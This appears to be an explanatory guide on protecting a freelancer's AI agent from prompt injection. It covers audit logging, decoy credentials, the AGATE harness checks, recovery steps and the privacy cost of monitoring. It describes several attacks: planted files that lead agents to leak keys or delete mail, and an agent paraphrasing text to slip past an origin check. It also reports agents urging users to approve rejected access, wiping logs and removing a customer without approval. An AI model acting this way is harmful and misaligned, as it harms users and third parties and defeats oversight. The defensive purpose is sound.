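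With separate identities, the freelancer can look for actions that don't fit the agent's job, such as opening a private repository while reviewing public issues. But alerts on merely unusual behavior will often be false alarms, because an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. A new client or a new kind of job would also trigger these alerts.

An agent's identity isn't enough to determine which task an action belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can be identical for two different ways of assigning actions to tasks. In the paper's example, an agent works on two tasks at once, reading and writing files in one service while reading and posting messages in another. The log would be the same whether each task used only one service or the tasks spanned both.

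Their solution is a gateway that labels each tool call, as it happens, with the permission it was made under, and tracks when one agent passes work to another. The freelancer could then list everything the agent touched during client A's job. An injected action would carry the same label as a legitimate one, so the freelancer could use the labels to find the extent of the damage but not its cause. The signed action descriptions in Ganesan's Agent Authenticator could serve a similar purpose.

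Few organizations seem to have such records. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 percent could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three agent frameworks and MCP's authorization rules and found that none provides a complete audit trail by default.

People harmed by someone else's agent have even less information. They can see what it did but not which company's model it used or whose account it ran under. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, which the company detected and contained. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

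Logs also need protection from the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with security agencies from four other countries, describes an employee who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it does. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

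### Alerts on changes that outlast the session

An attacker who fools the agent into creating a forwarding rule, an OAuth grant or a webhook doesn't need to fool it again. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging changes to identities and privileges and auditing them regularly. An immediate alert from the service would be better for the freelancer.

Alerts about new forwarding rules or grants are likely to be among the most useful, because few people create more than a handful a year. Most false alarms would come from the freelancer's own changes, such as connecting a new invoicing tool, and the freelancer would usually remember making them. A company that sets up integrations every day would get many more false alarms.

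The alert has to reach the freelancer without going through the agent. In Hossen's experiment, when the service rejected an agent's approval, the agent usually told the user to approve the access anyway. An agent that can delete mail can also delete an emailed warning. A notification on the freelancer's phone avoids both problems if it names the application and the account using the service's records. It still arrives after the change, so a stranger may already have received some messages. It also wouldn't catch a one-time theft that leaves no lasting change, such as the theft of a sign-in code.

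### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake key or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Its owner gets an alert if someone tries it. Defenders also plant fake files, accounts and database records, and the online service Canarytokens generates several kinds of decoy, according to *PHANTOM* (2026).

The freelancer could leave a fake cloud key where a thief would expect a real one. A script like the one in the Nx packages would probably copy it, and the freelancer would get an alert when the thief tried to use it. By then the thief may also have the real keys, so the alert is a reason to replace them all immediately.

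*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys against attacking agents on a mock service that stored records. In the first design, the decoys sat near a real key the service was leaking. The attacking agent ignored them in both sessions, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then put a decoy key where the real one had leaked and made the service block anyone who used the decoy.

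| Service | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The decoy identified the attacker, but only closing the leak prevented the attack. The experiments used one mock service and two small models, and the agents in the table's sessions were told where to look, so a stronger attacker might behave differently.

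Decoys can also cut off a legitimate agent. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, one had the correct key in its instructions but found the decoy, preferred it and lost its access. An agent may try anything that looks useful, so this result is a reason to doubt the claim in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) that any agent's call to a decoy tool is a confirmed attack, with no false alarms. Ghifiardi recommends an easily reversed response, such as a 15-minute block. The freelancer could likewise pause the agent and check what happened before canceling every credential.

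### Following data from source to destination

A log entry for one authorized call may look normal even when the sequence of calls is suspicious. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of website names. Reading the file and writing the record are both routine, but the value is really a server's key, and whoever controls that domain can read it.

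AGATE runs in the harness and judges security by changes to assets. The researchers list nine kinds of harm, including exposing credentials, redirecting something to a new recipient, deleting data irreversibly and planting text in an agent's memory. Reputation isn't among them. Before a tool call that crosses a protected boundary, such as one that sends data to an outside service, AGATE makes four checks:

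1. **Authority.** Either the operator's settings must allow the tool or the user must have approved this exact call. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers up to three uses. A document that merely claims the user gave approval doesn't count.
2. **Origin.** AGATE keeps fingerprints of short passages from the files, web pages and tool results the agent has read. If the call contains a matching passage, a policy determines whether text from that source may go to that destination.
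3. **Known dangers.** AGATE refuses a few recognizable kinds of command, such as wiping logs.
4. **Repetition.** If the agent acts on the same target again, AGATE asks for a new approval.

AGATE makes these decisions without a language model, so planted text can't influence them directly. It also records the reason for each decision beside the action, which would help the freelancer reconstruct an incident.

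The researchers collected 153 records of attack sequences, including some that the models refused to carry out. In one set of runs without AGATE, the agents carried out attacks worded as routine work in 23 of 52. In another set, where the attack was easier to recognize, they did so in 12 of 46. The two sets used different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

They then ran 63 scenarios with fake data and simulated tools, twice on each of two harnesses, for 252 runs. AGATE could block calls on DeepSeek Harness but only record them on OpenCode. Twelve scenarios involved business tools, such as refunds and email. The agent called the targeted tool with the expected recipient in all 12 on OpenCode and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness. The difference isn't a fair measure of AGATE's protection, because only the OpenCode agents received an instruction containing the scenario's content.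 Also, one of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message.

The other exposed a weakness in AGATE's origin check. A planted file claimed that the user had given standing permission to delete mail permanently. AGATE refused the agent's first attempt because it contained text from an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the details, and the deletion request went through to the simulated mailbox. Translating or paraphrasing stolen text could get past the check in the same way. The authority check also has a gap, because a limit on recipients may accept a message even if only one of them is approved.

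AGATE also refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from matching file names too loosely, and one correctly applied the policy. The evaluation didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result.

Reconstructing events from AGATE's records gave the same result each time for all 63 scenarios on both harnesses. The records are therefore consistent, but they may not be complete. In an earlier test with OpenClaw, the records omitted an effect that a tool had about 25 seconds after it finished.

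The freelancer's usual task would be difficult for AGATE because it involves copying a bug description from a client's email to GitHub. A policy could let client A's mail go only to client A's repository. This would stop the agent from copying client B's plans word for word into client A's repository, but the agent could still put client A's own plans in a public comment there.

### Recovering each asset

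If the freelancer discovers an attack, they should first stop the agent and its scheduled tasks. They should secure the mailbox next, because password reset links for other accounts arrive there. If malware may still be on the laptop, they should do all this from another device, or the malware could copy the new credentials too.

| Asset | Steps | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Sign out everywhere and change the password | Anything the attacker did while signed in |
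| Grants, forwarding rules and webhooks | Remove any the freelancer doesn't recognize | Copies of data already sent |
| Keys | Cancel the old key, create a new one and look for extra keys the attacker made | Bills and changes from earlier use |
| Files and agent memory | Restore a copy from before the attack | Disclosure, and any work done since that copy |
| Records in outside services | Use the service's history or undo period | Decisions people made using false records |
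| Money | Call the bank immediately and dispute the payment | Transfers the bank can't recover |
| Correspondence and reputation | Tell the people affected and correct false messages | What people read, and some lost trust |

Removing grants and rules is easy to forget, and changing the mailbox password doesn't necessarily do it.

Restoring files from a backup requires knowing when the attack began. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) damaged the memory, instructions and settings of agents that run on a user's computer, then tried to repair them. Backups stored out of the agent's reach undid every kind of damage tested, but someone had to choose one made before the damage. If a false instruction had been in the agent's memory for a month, every backup from that month would contain it. Detection tools were less dependable, because they either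 flagged much of the agents' normal activity or covered only some of the attacks.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause new harm. An agent restored to the moment before it paid an invoice may pay it again or reuse a permission it has already used up. ACRFence, one of the systems that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares, keeps a log of irreversible actions to prevent this. Another, Planarian, records a compensating action for each change to an outside service and carries it out during restoration. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds. None of the systems removes the need to check what has already happened at outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state.

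Some losses can't be remedied, such as leaked plans or a client who has left. Small losses can be permanent too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and couldn't put them back.

The freelancer should first warn any client who may have received a false invoice, since a quick call to the bank might still stop the payment. The freelancer should then warn the clients whose messages the attacker may have read. If the mail provider recorded which messages the agent opened, the freelancer might have to contact only three people. Without that record, the freelancer would have to assume the attacker had read the whole mailbox.

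### The privacy cost of monitoring

A monitor that reads every message could detect client B's plans in a reply to client A. But it would be another program with access to the mailbox, and its logs might contain a second copy of the correspondence. If the monitor uses a language model, planted text could influence it too. Anthropic concluded that "the investigation tooling is also an attack surface" after its staff discussed a working attack prompt on Slack, where other agents could read it.

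Products differ in how much content they record. Claude Cowork's event stream leaves out prompts, responses and the details of tool calls by default, although Anthropic warns that some older versions of its desktop app include them unless an administrator turns them off. The events still carry the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, and a folder's name might identify a client. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes full session transcripts for Enterprise customers, stored on Anthropic's servers. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announces a similar feature that can send prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's own monitoring system.

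Records that omit message content are enough for many of the most important alerts, such as those for a new forwarding rule, a use of a decoy key or 200 deletions in a minute. Mishra and Sharad designed their gateway to do this kind of monitoring without reading prompts or messages. But such records can't show that an ordinary reply contains another client's plans.

The freelancer could always keep records that omit message content and open the messages only after an alert. The mail provider already stores those messages, so the monitor doesn't need its own copy. If a stricter client wants every outgoing reply checked, the check could run on the freelancer's laptop and delete its copy of the text afterward. The freelancer should tell clients about either arrangement, because the mailbox contains their secrets too.
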